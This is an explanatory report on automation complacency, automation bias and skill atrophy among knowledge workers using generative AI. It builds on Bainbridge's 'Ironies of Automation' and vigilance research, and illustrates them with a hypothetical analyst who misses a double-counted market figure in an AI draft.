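# Automation complacency and skill loss among knowledge workers who use generative AI

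## The problem and the terms used to describe it

Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Copilot, that produces text, code, images or plans on request. Knowledge workers are people whose jobs consist mainly of handling information and making judgements, such as analysts, lawyers, programmers and accountants. When knowledge workers have the software do a task, their remaining work is mostly checking the output. They may check too little, and after enough months of checking instead of doing the task themselves, they may lose the knowledge they need to check well. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised both concerns about the operators of industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983).

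A hypothetical analyst writes a quarterly report on the European heat pump market. She used to take shipments from a trade association and revenues from company accounts, reconcile the two in a spreadsheet, and then write the text herself. Now an AI tool produces a draft in a few minutes and she has an hour to check it. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), a European Union site, describes the same shift across many jobs, with less effort going into the first version and more into framing the question, judging the output and taking responsibility for the result. The tool makes one error in this quarter's draft. It adds manufacturers' sales to wholesalers' sales, which counts most of the units twice and puts the market at €9 billion when it should be nearer €5 billion. She approves the draft and the client gets the wrong number.

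She could have missed the error in three ways. She may have read the draft for tone, fixed a heading and sent it on without checking the figure, though ten seconds of checking would have been enough for her to see it was absurd. Or she may have looked closely and thought the figure was fine because her knowledge had faded. Three years ago she knew the rough size of this market and knew that wholesalers resell what manufacturers ship, but she has not reconciled the two series since. Or she may have joined the firm after it adopted the tool and never reconciled the two series, so she does not know to suspect double counting.

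The three cases are easy to confuse because the client receives the same copy in each. It helps to give the analyst the draft again and tell her that one figure in it is wrong. If she finds the error, she had the knowledge but wasn't paying enough attention. If she cannot, her old reports will suggest whether she once could have. The remedy depends on the result, since an extra hour does little for an analyst who cannot recognise the error, and a refresher course is wasted on one who never reads the figures.

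The test is crude, because avoiding a mistake in one's own spreadsheet and spotting it in a finished draft may not be the same skill. The distinction matters because evidence that people check AI output less than they should, and that they lose skill by using it, does not show that the lost skill makes them miss AI errors. An analyst may become slow and clumsy at building a market model and still notice a market size that is nearly double what it should be.

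### Terms for checking and accepting

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its real chance of error warrants. Suppose an analyst uses generative AI to draft reports that each contain 80 figures, and the tool gets one figure in 400 wrong, independently of the others. About 18 drafts in 100 will contain at least one wrong figure. If she checks eight figures picked at random in each draft and corrects any errors she finds, about 16 in 100 will still go out with a wrong figure. Whether eight is too few depends on how much harm a wrong figure could do. It is plainly too few for a client about to build a factory, but it may be sensible for an internal newsletter. The analyst probably doesn't know the error rate for her kind of report, which makes it harder to judge how much checking is enough.

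Psychologists who study automation often use a narrower definition. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper that develops a scale for measuring the tendency, definitions vary but generally agree on three points: a person is monitoring an automated system, she monitors it less often than some norm requires, and performance fails as a result. Requiring a failure is awkward in office work, because it would make the analyst complacent this quarter but not last quarter, when she skimmed just as fast and the draft happened to be right. It is better to use the word for the habit, whether or not a failure follows.

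Automation bias concerns what the analyst does with the output. She either follows a wrong output or fails to act because the system gave no warning. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on automated advice in hiring, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues: people use automated cues "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In other words, they use the cues as a rule of thumb instead of looking carefully for themselves. If the analyst copies the €9 billion figure into her recommendation, she makes what these researchers call an error of commission. Suppose the tool also highlights any figure it cannot trace to a source, but does not highlight this one. If she does not check the figure for that reason, she makes an error of omission.

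*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the empirical studies of both, treats complacency and automation bias as different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, with attention playing the central role. A person can still show automation bias without complacency. For example, an analyst might look up the trade association's data, find €5 billion there, and decide that the tool's different figure must be right. She is biased toward the tool but not complacent, because she checked its answer properly.

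Overreliance means accepting incorrect AI output, as defined in *Overreliance on AI* (Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2022), a Microsoft review of about 60 papers. All three versions of the analyst overrelied in this sense, which applies regardless of why the user accepted the output.

Some papers define overreliance more broadly. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (2025) includes inappropriately delegating a decision to a language model, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes this broader definition as typical. Under it, the analyst could overrely by letting the tool choose which country her client should enter, even if the choice turned out well. An older usage causes more confusion because it treats overreliance as the cause of poor checking. Parasuraman and Riley define misuse of automation as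 overreliance, which they say can result in failures of monitoring and in decision biases. The Microsoft review instead uses the word for the mistaken acceptance that results. The meaning of a finding that "overreliance rose" therefore depends on what the researchers measured.

### Terms for skill

Cognitive offloading is handing a mental task to an outside aid, such as a shopping list or a spreadsheet. The term doesn't imply harm, and the analyst was offloading her arithmetic long before she had an AI tool. *AI as Part of Self* (2026), a position paper, identifies the danger as "unstructured delegation", which it says may lead to deskilling. The paper also contrasts generative AI with earlier tools, which supported separate mental functions, because generative AI generates explanations, synthesises evidence and recommends actions. The heat-pump report is a small example of this difference.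 The error arose because the AI tool selected which columns to add up, a choice the analyst had made herself when she used the spreadsheet.

Skill atrophy is the loss, through disuse, of a skill a person once had. An example is the analyst who could have caught the double counting three years ago. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) links greater decay to fewer repetitions after a person first masters a skill. It also warns that work done through AI can give a false impression of repetition. The analyst has signed twelve quarterly reports in three years and would probably call herself well practiced, though she built none of them.

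A worker's unaided performance, or how well she does the task without the tool, would show whether she has lost skill. She may eventually have to work this way because the tool is down or its draft is unusable. Automation researchers use the term "take-over" for the moment when a person must do by hand what the machine was doing.

Failure to form a skill is a separate problem, in which a person never acquires the skill because the tool did the work she would have learned it from. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) describes how this might happen in product development. If the software generates the ideas, simulates the consumers and drafts the communications, junior staff lose the work that develops judgement, and the firm may end up with practised users of AI output who cannot tell when it is wrong. The paper presents this last step, from missing skill to missed errors, as a possibility.

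Atrophy is also easier to detect than failure to form a skill. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, points out that when a skill atrophies, earlier assessments show competence and later ones show the decline. A junior who never learned the skill has no earlier record of competence, and *Innovating with Generative AI* predicts that her gap will stay invisible until a really new problem turns up. Researchers can look for atrophy by comparing a person's performance over time, but to find a skill that never formed, they have to compare people who learned with the tool and people who learned without it.

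Deskilling, finally, is the removal of skilled work from a job, though the person who holds the job may be as able as ever. The analyst's job lost its most demanding part on her first morning with the AI tool, but she had forgotten nothing. Bainbridge used the word this way for jobs that automation reduces to monitoring, as do economists. Cantarella, Molinari and Strozzi (2026), in *Becoming The Man Without Qualities?*, study deskilling from 2011 to 2025 with O*NET, a database of what American occupations require. Such data can show that jobs require less skill, but not that any particular person has lost skill.

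Deskilling in this sense is also partly a management decision. *GAI and skills* notes that past studies often traced it to deliberate choices about how to implement a system, though the technology sets limits too. The analyst's employer could have kept her building the model and used the AI tool to check it for mistakes.

The current literature uses terms loosely. *AI as Teammate* uses "de-skilling" for what this report calls skill atrophy, and *Innovating with Generative AI* extends "deskilling" to juniors who never learned the skills. An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, describes both the possible erosion of skills that people stop using and the downward pressure on wages when AI lets people with little training do the same work. Wages could fall in this way because the job no longer requires the skill, even if no one's abilities have changed.

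### Bainbridge and the reception of her paper

Bainbridge is a British cognitive psychologist who began studying industrial operators at Oxford in the early 1960s. Her doctorate, completed in 1972, was on process control, and one of her main case studies concerned operators who allocated electricity among a steelworks' arc furnaces. By 1983 she was at University College London. *Ironies of Automation* began as an uninvited conference talk in Baden-Baden in September 1982, and the control-engineering journal *Automatica* published it the next year as a five-page "Brief Paper". It deals mainly with the process industries, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. It argues that automating most of a job leaves people with the hardest parts and takes away the practice those parts need.

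Bainbridge's short paper, *Ironies of Automation*, has been widely cited. In a 2017 review titled *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, Strauch reported that Google Scholar listed 1,800 scholarly works citing it in early November 2016, compared with 564 for Wiener and Curry (1980) and 488 for Norman (1990), two other influential papers on automation. Strauch, who had worked at the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, argues from later accidents that the problems Bainbridge described remain open. He also presents her work as an extension of ideas from Jens Rasmussen, a well-known theorist of operator error. Bainbridge firmly rejects this. She has written that she learned her methods before Rasmussen published on operators, and that his models leave out the overview of a changing situation that a person needs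 in order to take control.

In *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) revisited the original paper after three decades, using case studies from three fields that depend on technology. They found that machines had become faster and more reliable, but the ironies remained. They also found new ironies in cloud computing, where cheap capacity lets developers bypass company procedures and build less dependable systems. They acknowledge that their reliance on published or reported cases makes it hard to say how widespread the problems are.

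More recently, *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) applied her notion of irony, a solution that makes the problem bigger, to the whole discipline that studies people and machines at work. None of this tests her argument in an office. Citations measure influence, and people who investigate air crashes can cite an argument for forty years without anyone testing it on market analysts.

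### What each kind of evidence can show

A theory such as Bainbridge's supplies mechanisms, which are reasons to expect that a person in a certain position will do badly. A mechanism can be real but too weak to matter in a given office, so its effect needs to be measured. An experiment can establish a cause. If researchers randomly assign analysts to work with or without an AI tool, and the groups then differ in how well they build a market model by hand, the tool caused the difference, at least for that task and period. The period is usually short, which seriously limits what experiments can show about the effects of three years of disuse. A survey yields associations between things that people report. The 2025 survey by Lee and colleagues, for instance, measured "critical thinking" through workers' own reports of six activities from Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of learning goals that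 runs from recall to evaluation. Workers can't report errors they never noticed.

An observational study follows people through their ordinary work and can pick up slow changes that an experiment would miss, but it leaves the cause uncertain. If a firm's analysts do worse without the tool a year after it arrived, the cause may be the tool, a new client list, a heavier workload or the departure of the two best analysts. A case report, such as an accident investigation or a news story about a lawyer who filed invented citations, shows that something happened and is therefore possible. It doesn't show how often it happens, because nobody writes up the drafts that someone checked properly.

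## Bainbridge's 1983 argument

Bainbridge opens her paper with two definitions. An irony is a combination of circumstances whose result is "the direct opposite of what might be expected". A paradox is a statement that seems absurd but may be well founded. The looser sense that Hollnagel and Dekker take from her is closer to her abstract, where she warns that automation may expand the problems with the operator instead of removing them. But her definition of irony requires only that an expectation turn out wrong. A plant can have fewer accidents after automation and still be ironic in her sense, if its engineers expected to stop depending on the operators and now depend on them more.

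A designer may think operators are unreliable and inefficient, and so try to remove them from the system. Bainbridge finds two ironies in this attitude. First, designers also make mistakes, and these can be a major source of operating problems. Second, operators still have to do whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. Nobody chose those tasks because they suit a person or belong together, so the operator may get "an arbitrary collection of tasks" and little help in doing them.

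Bainbridge had no figures on designer error. She says people who had collected them were reluctant to publish because some kinds of error get reported more readily than others and investigators may disagree about whose error it was. A 1979 air crash shows the kind of error she meant. *Flight-Deck Automation* (Wiener and Curry, 1980), a NASA memorandum whose journal version she cites, describes a twin-engined airliner with a device that sensed a loss of engine power and feathered the propeller, turning its blades edge-on to the air. The device was meant to stop crews from shutting down the wrong engine after a power failure. Shortly after take-off from Los Angeles, a hose in the sensing mechanism broke, and the device feathered the propeller of the healthy right engine. The crew then shut down the left engine, the one still working, and the aircraft came down in the Pacific.

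### The take-over argument

Bainbridge divides the operator's remaining work into monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails. She discusses taking over first, in an argument with five steps.

1. To take over an abnormal process, an operator needs the manual skill to steady it, enough long-term knowledge to diagnose the fault, and a current picture of what the process is doing.
2. Manual skill and knowledge last only if the operator uses them and sees the results, and the current picture takes time at the controls to build up.
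3. Automatic control takes away that use.
4. When operators have to take over, something has probably gone wrong, so the process needs unusual actions and more skill than average.
5. So operators are least prepared when the plant most needs them.

Bainbridge's discussion of manual skill draws on studies of process operators making a step change, which means moving a quantity such as temperature from one steady level to another. Experienced operators needed very few actions, and the process moved quickly and smoothly to the new level. With inexperienced operators, it swung back and forth around the target. Bainbridge says disuse particularly damages the fine judgement of timing and of gain, which is the size of a correction relative to the error.

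An invented example shows why gain matters. Suppose a vessel is 10 degrees too cold. An operator with the right feel for the valve brings the vessel to its target in one correction. An operator who overcorrects by 80 per cent makes it 8 degrees too hot. If he keeps overcorrecting by the same proportion, the vessel becomes 6.4 degrees too cold, then 5.1 degrees too hot. If he overcorrects by more than 100 per cent, each swing is bigger than the last.

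Bainbridge warns that a formerly expert operator who has spent his time watching an automated plant "may now be an inexperienced one", and that he may set the process oscillating when he takes over. He can no longer confidently predict what adjusting a valve will do, so he waits to see the effect of each change. If a reading looks odd, he can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he misjudged his last correction. He then has to make further corrections to undo his own, which adds to his work at a critical time.

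Diagnosis depends on knowing how the process behaves. Operators who teach themselves to run a plant learn propositions about it, such as that opening a certain valve cools a certain vessel after a few minutes, and work out strategies from them. An unfamiliar fault calls for a new strategy, so they have to recall the relevant propositions. Bainbridge argues that people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and she asks the reader to consider a subject they once passed an exam in at school and haven't thought about since. She also argues that people acquire such knowledge only by using it and finding out whether it worked. She expects trainees who are taught in a classroom without practical exercises to understand and remember little, because they have no framework to fit the material into.

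Bainbridge calls the operator's current picture of the process "working storage". It consists less of raw readings than of the predictions and decisions the operator has made from them, including what he means to do next. Manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking control, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over an automated plant in a hurry doesn't have that time, so he acts on very little information.

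Operators lose their current picture of the process faster than they lose skill or knowledge. An operator who worked the valves by hand last week may be in excellent practice and still take over badly today because he hasn't been following the process this morning. Cases that seem to support Bainbridge's argument often support only this part of it. Strauch, for instance, describes a cruise ship whose captain and staff captain gave the automatic navigation system the wrong sea state. The ship began to wander, and they raised the limit on its turns to silence the alarms, which made the steering worse. They then handed the watch to the second mate and left the bridge. Within minutes the turns had grown. The mate switched to manual steering and sent the ship into widening swings until it heeled 24 degrees, injuring 298 of the 4,454 people on board.

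Strauch thinks events followed Bainbridge's predictions almost precisely, and the oscillation is clear. But the mate struggled because he didn't know what settings his seniors had chosen. Strauch gives no evidence that the mate had once steered better, and the investigators mentioned inadequate training in the navigation system. The case shows someone taking over without knowing the system's current state, but it shows little about the loss of a skill.

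Wiener and Curry had more direct, though informal, evidence on skill. Trainers had noticed skill losses in pilots who used automatic equipment extensively. One group was copilots on highly automated wide-body jets who went on to become captains on narrow-body jets with much less automation. The trainers began asking them to switch off the automatic systems for a while before the transition, and felt that this had solved the problem. Many pilots were already doing so on their own. Wiener and Curry also reported that no accident or incident inquiry had named lost flying proficiency as a contributing factor.

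They listed as open questions how fast manual skills deteriorate and what practice is needed to prevent it. Bainbridge doesn't answer them either, and without a rate, her argument predicts that skills will decline but not by how much. If a skill takes ten years to fade noticeably and the operator uses it once a year, step 2 is true but matters little.

Bainbridge herself states a limit to step 3. If alarms are frequent throughout the day, the operator gets plenty of experience controlling the process and thinking about it as part of his normal work. He gets out of practice when he hardly ever has to take over. She therefore suggests, as "perhaps the final irony", that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. Suppose five crews share a plant where someone has to take over three times a week, so each crew gets about 30 take-overs a year. If engineers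 reduce this to one take-over every two years, each crew can expect one in a decade, and the owner has to pay for simulator training to provide the rest of the practice.

The improved plant may still be safer. If the old plant's well-practised crews botch 1 take-over in 100, it has about three botched take-overs every two years. If the new plant's rusty crews botch half of theirs, it has one every four years. This is consistent with Bainbridge's argument, which concerns how well prepared the operator is, not the total number of accidents. Wiener and Curry, who shared most of her worries, credited automatic ground-proximity warnings with a dramatic fall after 1974 in the number of aircraft that flew into terrain, despite pilots' complaints about false alarms.

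The argument also depends on time pressure. Bainbridge accepts manual shut-down where the process can safely run on for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wants a reliable automatic response. She says that if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. She ends the paper by observing that people who work without time pressure "can be impressive problem solvers". Her examples are the researchers whose ingenious proposals she has just reviewed, but her account of operators also explains why time would help. A few minutes let an operator rebuild his picture of the process, though they do much less to restore knowledge he has forgotten.

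### The monitoring argument

Bainbridge argues that these difficulties remain even if the operator only has to watch the automatic system and call a supervisor when it goes wrong, because the supervisor will be out of practice too. Strauch found an example in an oil pipeline that burst near Marshall, Michigan, in 2010. For more than 17 hours, the operators in a distant control room mistook the alarms for signs of a harmless break in the flow inside the pipe, and the supervisors they called in agreed. The operators twice started the pumps to close the supposed gap, which pushed more oil out through the rupture.

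Most of Bainbridge's case against relying on human monitors would hold even if nobody had lost any skill. She begins with attention, citing Norman Mackworth's finding that even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter on sustained attention, traces his work to a wartime problem. British airmen who searched the Bay of Biscay for submarines by radar missed more blips the longer they watched, though they were well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked Mackworth to find out why. He had people watch a pointer that moved round a dial in regular steps and report the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10 per cent after half an hour, then declined more slowly for the rest of a two-hour session.

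Many later experiments confirmed the decline. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, presents results from three laboratories in which people detected about 67 to 85 per cent of the signals at the start and about 50 to 75 per cent at the end. Mackworth also found that a half-hour break, an interruption such as a telephone call, or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, which supports Bainbridge's remark about motivation.

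She concludes that it is "humanly impossible" to monitor for unlikely abnormalities. The experiments don't support so strong a claim, since the watchers still caught at least half the signals. The decline also varies with the task. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments in which people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed a fair number of signals throughout. In another experiment, with three displays, performance began to fall from the first signal. In a control room, a reading that drifts out of range usually stays there, which makes it easier to catch than a brief jump of a pointer. But people detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rarer, and a serious fault in a plant may come once a year, compared with about 30 signals an hour in the three laboratories.

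Researchers still disagree about what declines. Signal detection theory, which psychologists brought to the problem in the early 1960s, separates a watcher's sensitivity from his criterion. Sensitivity is how well he can tell a signal from the background, and the criterion is how sure he must be before he reports one. The usual measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Suppose hits fall from 85 to 75 per cent over a watch while false alarms fall from 5 to about 2 per cent. Then d′ stays close to 2.7, so the watcher sees as well as before but has become more reluctant to report. *Vigilance and Target Detection* says a substantial number of studies found this pattern, perhaps because people learn during the experiment how rare the signals are. *The vigilance decrement* adds that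 some watchers may simply stop attending, by looking away or daydreaming, which is hard to distinguish statistically from a change in both sensitivity and criterion.

Bainbridge accepts that if operators can't watch for rare faults, an alarm should alert them, but she asks who will notice when the alarm system isn't working. She thinks the operator won't, because people do not monitor an automatic system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Plants traditionally made operators keep a log of the readings to force them to pay attention, but she observes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

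This describes automation complacency, though Bainbridge never uses the word "complacency" in her paper. Wiener and Curry do, quoting an airline training manager who complained of "a tendency to breed inactivity or complacency" in good first officers who had spent as little as eight or nine months on a highly automated aircraft. His airline responded by doubling part of their training time. Wiener and Curry also include complacency, alongside boredom and the erosion of competence, in a diagram of what happens as machines take over control.

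Bainbridge's wording has the advantage of not suggesting a fault of character, but it doesn't settle whether the operator is watching too little. Watching a very reliable system less closely may be a reasonable use of his time. Wiener and Curry suspected that the dangerous systems are the moderately reliable ones. Operators expect a poor system to fail and get good at dealing with it. An excellent system seldom fails, but one in between may seem excellent until it does.

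Automatic control can also hide a fault from someone who is watching. Bainbridge notes that a controller may "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it, so no trend is visible until the process is beyond control. Strauch describes a flight to San Francisco that fits this well, although he uses it mainly to discuss long hours of monitoring. A Boeing 747 lost power in one of its four engines at 41,000 feet. The autopilot held the course by steering increasingly hard against the uneven thrust until it reached its limit and disengaged, and the aircraft went into a spiral dive. The pilots regained control and landed. Investigators faulted the captain for not monitoring his instruments properly.

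Bainbridge's last point about monitoring is that even an alert operator cannot do the job. The plant's owner installed the automatic system because it controls the plant better than the operator, and then asked the operator to check its work. If engineers can specify a decision completely, a computer can make it faster than a person, weigh more factors and apply more exact criteria. The operator therefore can't check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can at most judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge asks on what basis the operator would accept or reject them if the owner brought in the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough. She concludes that the "human monitor has been given an impossible task."

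A person monitoring an automated system may be quite able to catch badly wrong decisions, even though they can't confirm that each decision is the best one. Someone who could never work out the cheapest mixture of fuels for a furnace can still see that it is about to overheat. Bainbridge partly concedes this when she says that catastrophic failures are relatively easy to identify. Her argument is strongest for errors that are too small to look absurd but large enough to do harm.

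More practice would not help the operator catch such an error if the computer works too fast or weighs too many factors for him to follow. The monitoring argument is therefore more pessimistic than the take-over argument, in which the operator could in principle keep up his skills. Bainbridge suggests that the computer should use methods, and work at a pace, that the operator can follow, even if this is technically less efficient.

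### Later generations, boredom and pay

The take-over argument implies that problems will be delayed, because the first people to monitor an automated plant are usually those who used to run it by hand and still know how. Bainbridge reports "some concern" that the automated systems of her day relied on these operators' skills, which later generations could not be expected to have. If she is right, a plant's good record in the years after automation is weak evidence that the arrangement works. An operator who was 35 when the automatic system arrived might stay for 25 years, and his replacement would never have controlled the process by hand in normal operation.

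She cites no study for this, although one had appeared the year before. In *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, Kessel and Wickens (1982) reported an experiment with 18 people, some of whom controlled a moving display by hand while others only monitored it. Both groups had to detect changes in how the system behaved. An earlier experiment of theirs, described in *The Internal Model*, changed the order of the control dynamics, so that, for example, moving the stick might set the cursor's acceleration instead of its speed. In the 1982 experiment, the controllers detected changes faster and more accurately than the monitors. Controllers who later switched to monitoring benefited from their experience, but monitors who switched to controlling did not.

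That is what one would expect if the first generation of monitors relies on skill from manual work. It is also relevant to the link between lost skill and missed errors, which Bainbridge leaves rather loose. She says that her points about taking over have implications for monitoring, and that the monitor of a complicated process must know what correct behaviour looks like. In a batch process, for example, temperatures and pressures should follow a set course over time, and the monitor needs special training or a special display to know whether they do. Hollnagel and Dekker attribute a blunter claim to her, that unskilled monitors wouldn't know what they were looking at or for. Kessel and Wickens give that claim some experimental support, but on a small scale and with a tracking task. Their result shows that controlling a system first helps people monitor it, but not how much of that benefit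 remains after ten years of monitoring.

Bainbridge thought that automation would also change how operators felt about their work. She knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift to stop operators from switching the process to manual. She took this as a sign of how much skill matters to people. An operator who keeps his skill knows that he can take over if he has to. Without that assurance, he has one of the worst kinds of job, "very boring but very responsible", with no chance to acquire or maintain the abilities it requires.

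The operators in the anecdote may instead have distrusted the automatic system, or just wanted something to do at night. Whatever their reason, they were getting the practice that operators need according to the take-over argument, and the managers who stayed up to prevent it were making them worse at handling emergencies. The pilots who switched off their autopilots were doing much the same thing, but specifically to stay proficient.

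Skill also gives workers status, both at work and outside it. Operators whose jobs have shrunk to monitoring may insist on high pay as the last symbol of that status. Bainbridge counts the resulting pay differentials among the ironies because, she says, the content of the job no longer justifies the status. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of her paper. If operators need more than average skill to handle the plant's hardest problems, employers have good reason to pay for that skill, even though the job is easier on most days and operators rarely use it.

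Bainbridge had slightly firmer evidence on health, from a preliminary 1979 Dutch study by Ekkers and colleagues. The study correlated features of control systems with operators' own reports of their health and sense of achievement. Operators reported less stress and better health where the process was easy to control, whether by hand or with adequate automatic equipment. This suggests that badly designed automation was more to blame than automation itself, though a correlation can't prove it.

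### The evidence behind the argument

The paper contains no new data. Strauch points out that Bainbridge, unlike Wiener and Curry, cites no specific accidents. She reasons from studies of process operators, including her own, from laboratory psychology, and from what she had seen or heard of in industry. She cites Mackworth's experiments on the limits of attention, but gives no reference for her statement that physical skills deteriorate when people don't use them, even though the take-over argument depends on it.

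The operator studies Bainbridge cites compare experienced people with inexperienced ones. She had no study that followed the same operators through a long period of monitoring, so her conclusion depends on the assumption that an out-of-practice expert resembles a beginner. That may be true for the first few minutes, but someone who once had a skill may recover it much faster than a beginner could learn it, in which case a short warm-up would remove much of the danger. Wiener and Curry raised the question of a "warmup" delay when a passive monitor becomes an active controller, but left it open.

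Bainbridge says that people retrieve knowledge better when they use it often, but her paper supports this only by appealing to the reader's memory of school. She cites a 1979 review by the psychologist Fergus Craik for a different point, that people remember information better the more they have processed it for meaning. From this she speculates that an operator may learn less about a process from a display that is too easy to take in.

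She also reports results that complicate her case. In experiments by Ephrath and Young, people performed better by hand when they had a single quantity to control, but better with an autopilot in a busier cockpit simulator. Johannsen and Rouse found that pilots on autopilot reported planning in less depth when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but planning more when the emergency was in the aircraft itself. They explained that the autopilot was dealing with the abnormal outside conditions, whereas during an emergency in the aircraft it freed the pilot to think. Automating routine control can therefore leave a person better able to handle a fault, provided they still have the skills to do so.

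## Whether the argument carries over to office work with generative AI

Most of Bainbridge's paper is about machines that control a process, but near the end she turns to computers that advise the person in control. She says such a computer might advise on the cause of a problem, which problems matter most, what actions are available and how to carry them out. Office workers now ask ChatGPT much the same questions. Bainbridge objected that people who follow advice get "no practice in being 'intelligent'" and react more slowly, and in a less integrated way, than people who work out the steps themselves.

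Slow reactions hardly matter when an analyst writes a quarterly report on heat pumps, but lack of practice might. Suppose the AI tool tells her to use manufacturers' sales and leave out wholesalers'. She gets the right market size without having to work out why the two series overlap. Bainbridge thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then expect them to work out what to do when the instructions don't cover a situation.

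She speculated that people learn less from a display that is too easy to take in, and this also seems to apply to software that condenses forty pages of company accounts into one clear paragraph. But it is still mostly speculation. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) say the evidence that people remember less when they hand such work to a machine is largely inconclusive.

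### Later versions of the argument

Lee and colleagues also paraphrase Bainbridge as arguing that if machines do the routine tasks and leave the exceptions to the user, the user loses routine chances to practise judgement and is unprepared when an exception comes. This is a fair summary of her take-over argument, but it assumes that something separates the exceptions from the routine work. In a control room, an alarm often does this. A generative AI tool usually drafts both and presents them together. The analyst's double-counted market size was an exception, and the tool handled it wrongly without returning it to her. She never took over because she did not know she needed to. Bainbridge's monitoring argument therefore fits office work better, and lost skill is most harmful there if it makes people worse at noticing errors.

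In *Ironies of Generative AI*, Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024) compare decades of research on automation with early user studies of generative AI, mostly of programmers. They find a similar shift from producing output to evaluating it. One programmer said they didn't immediately see a mistake in generated code and didn't understand the code as well as if they had written it. Others couldn't use their intuition to locate bugs, and ended up rewriting or abandoning the code.

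These problems arise because the worker didn't do this particular task themselves. A programmer whose skills are fully up to date has the same trouble with a colleague's code, so the studies don't show that anyone's ability had declined. Simkute and colleagues don't claim otherwise, since their subject is lost productivity.

Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of Artificial Intelligence*, starts from the "automation conundrum": the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely the people overseeing it are to know what is going on and be able to take over. Her evidence comes largely from aircraft, cars and other systems that keep moving while people watch them. She expects AI to make the problem worse because users can't see how a learned system works, and because it may change after they have got used to it. An analyst who learned last year that her tool invents citations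 may still be checking citations when a newer version mostly fails at something else. Endsley is more cautious about skill loss, repeating Bainbridge's warning about atrophy but saying that relatively little research had looked at how AI affects the skills people need.

Three years later, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argued in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising AI wears down the attention, judgement and knowledge that supervision requires. This is a position paper with no experiment of its own, and its claim covers processes that work at very different speeds. An overseer who is tired after two hours of approvals may recover by the next morning, but one who has forgotten how to do the work won't relearn it overnight.

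### Five differences between a control room and an office

Bainbridge's argument relies on conditions that were common in process plants. Some of these conditions are missing in offices, but their absence doesn't always weaken the argument.

| Condition | Bainbridge's control room | Office work with generative AI | Effect on her argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Sometimes only seconds or minutes | Often hours or days | Weakens the take-over argument |
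| Failures | Rare, and she wanted them to be obvious | Often frequent but easy to overlook | Strengthens the monitoring argument |
| Division of work | The designer automates what he can and leaves the rest | The worker often chooses what to delegate | Weakens it if workers keep the practice they need |
| Overseer | An operator watches a system that others designed and set up | The person who wants the output also checks it | Could go either way |
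| Standard | Target values for temperature, pressure and so on | Often several acceptable answers | Makes errors harder to define |

The biggest difference is probably that the analyst has more time than a plant operator. She can put the draft aside, open the trade association's data and spend an hour finding out how the market is structured, without equipment overheating in the meantime. She can rebuild her understanding of the calculation and even look up some of what she has forgotten, so being out of practice should matter less for her than for the operator. Looking things up helps only if she suspects a problem, though.

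She also has to use the time for checking. The workers whom Lee and colleagues surveyed said time pressure and the limits of their job were among the things that kept them from thinking critically about AI output. A firm that bought the tool to save hours won't want her to spend them all on checking. Bainbridge mentions a study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with computer help, because operators made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their work. Simkute and colleagues describe a similar result with an early version of Copilot, a coding assistant. Programmers using it failed to finish their tasks more often than those with ordinary autocomplete, and were no faster when they did finish. Current tools are much better, but thorough checking still uses up some of the time they save.

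Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". She even advised against designing them to deteriorate gradually under strain, as people do, because gradual decline is hard to spot. Generative AI often fails in ways that are hard to notice. Programmers told researchers that it introduces subtle bugs that people would not introduce when writing code by hand. Endsley adds that fluent, confident prose can hide the cues people use to judge information, such as where it came from, how recent it is and whether other sources conflict with it. A well-written sentence can give the wrong market size with no visible sign of a mistake, such as the error message that a broken spreadsheet formula may show.

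People get practice only from the errors they notice, so a tool's frequent errors may not keep them in practice the way Bainbridge thought frequent alarms did for operators. Suppose a tool makes 20 errors in an analyst's reports over a year and she finds five. She has seen only a quarter of its errors, and if she checks less carefully as a result, she will find even fewer the next year. A client's complaint about an error she missed would correct her impression of the tool, but many clients never find out.

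Unlike Bainbridge's operators, the analyst can often choose which tasks to hand over. She can reconcile the two sales series herself and let the tool write the introduction. Some pilots similarly switched off their autopilots to stay proficient. If workers kept doing the tasks that maintain their judgement, Bainbridge's argument about skill would be much weaker.

They may not recognise those tasks. In the studies that Simkute and colleagues review, users felt most confident handing over simple or repetitive work, such as standard blocks of code, and kept the harder job of breaking a problem into parts. But Bainbridge warned that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder. Dull work also sometimes teaches people things. The analyst matched up two tedious columns of numbers and learned from them that wholesalers resell what manufacturers ship. She would gladly give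 that sort of task away. Her employer may also make the choice for her by setting a deadline she can meet only with the tool.

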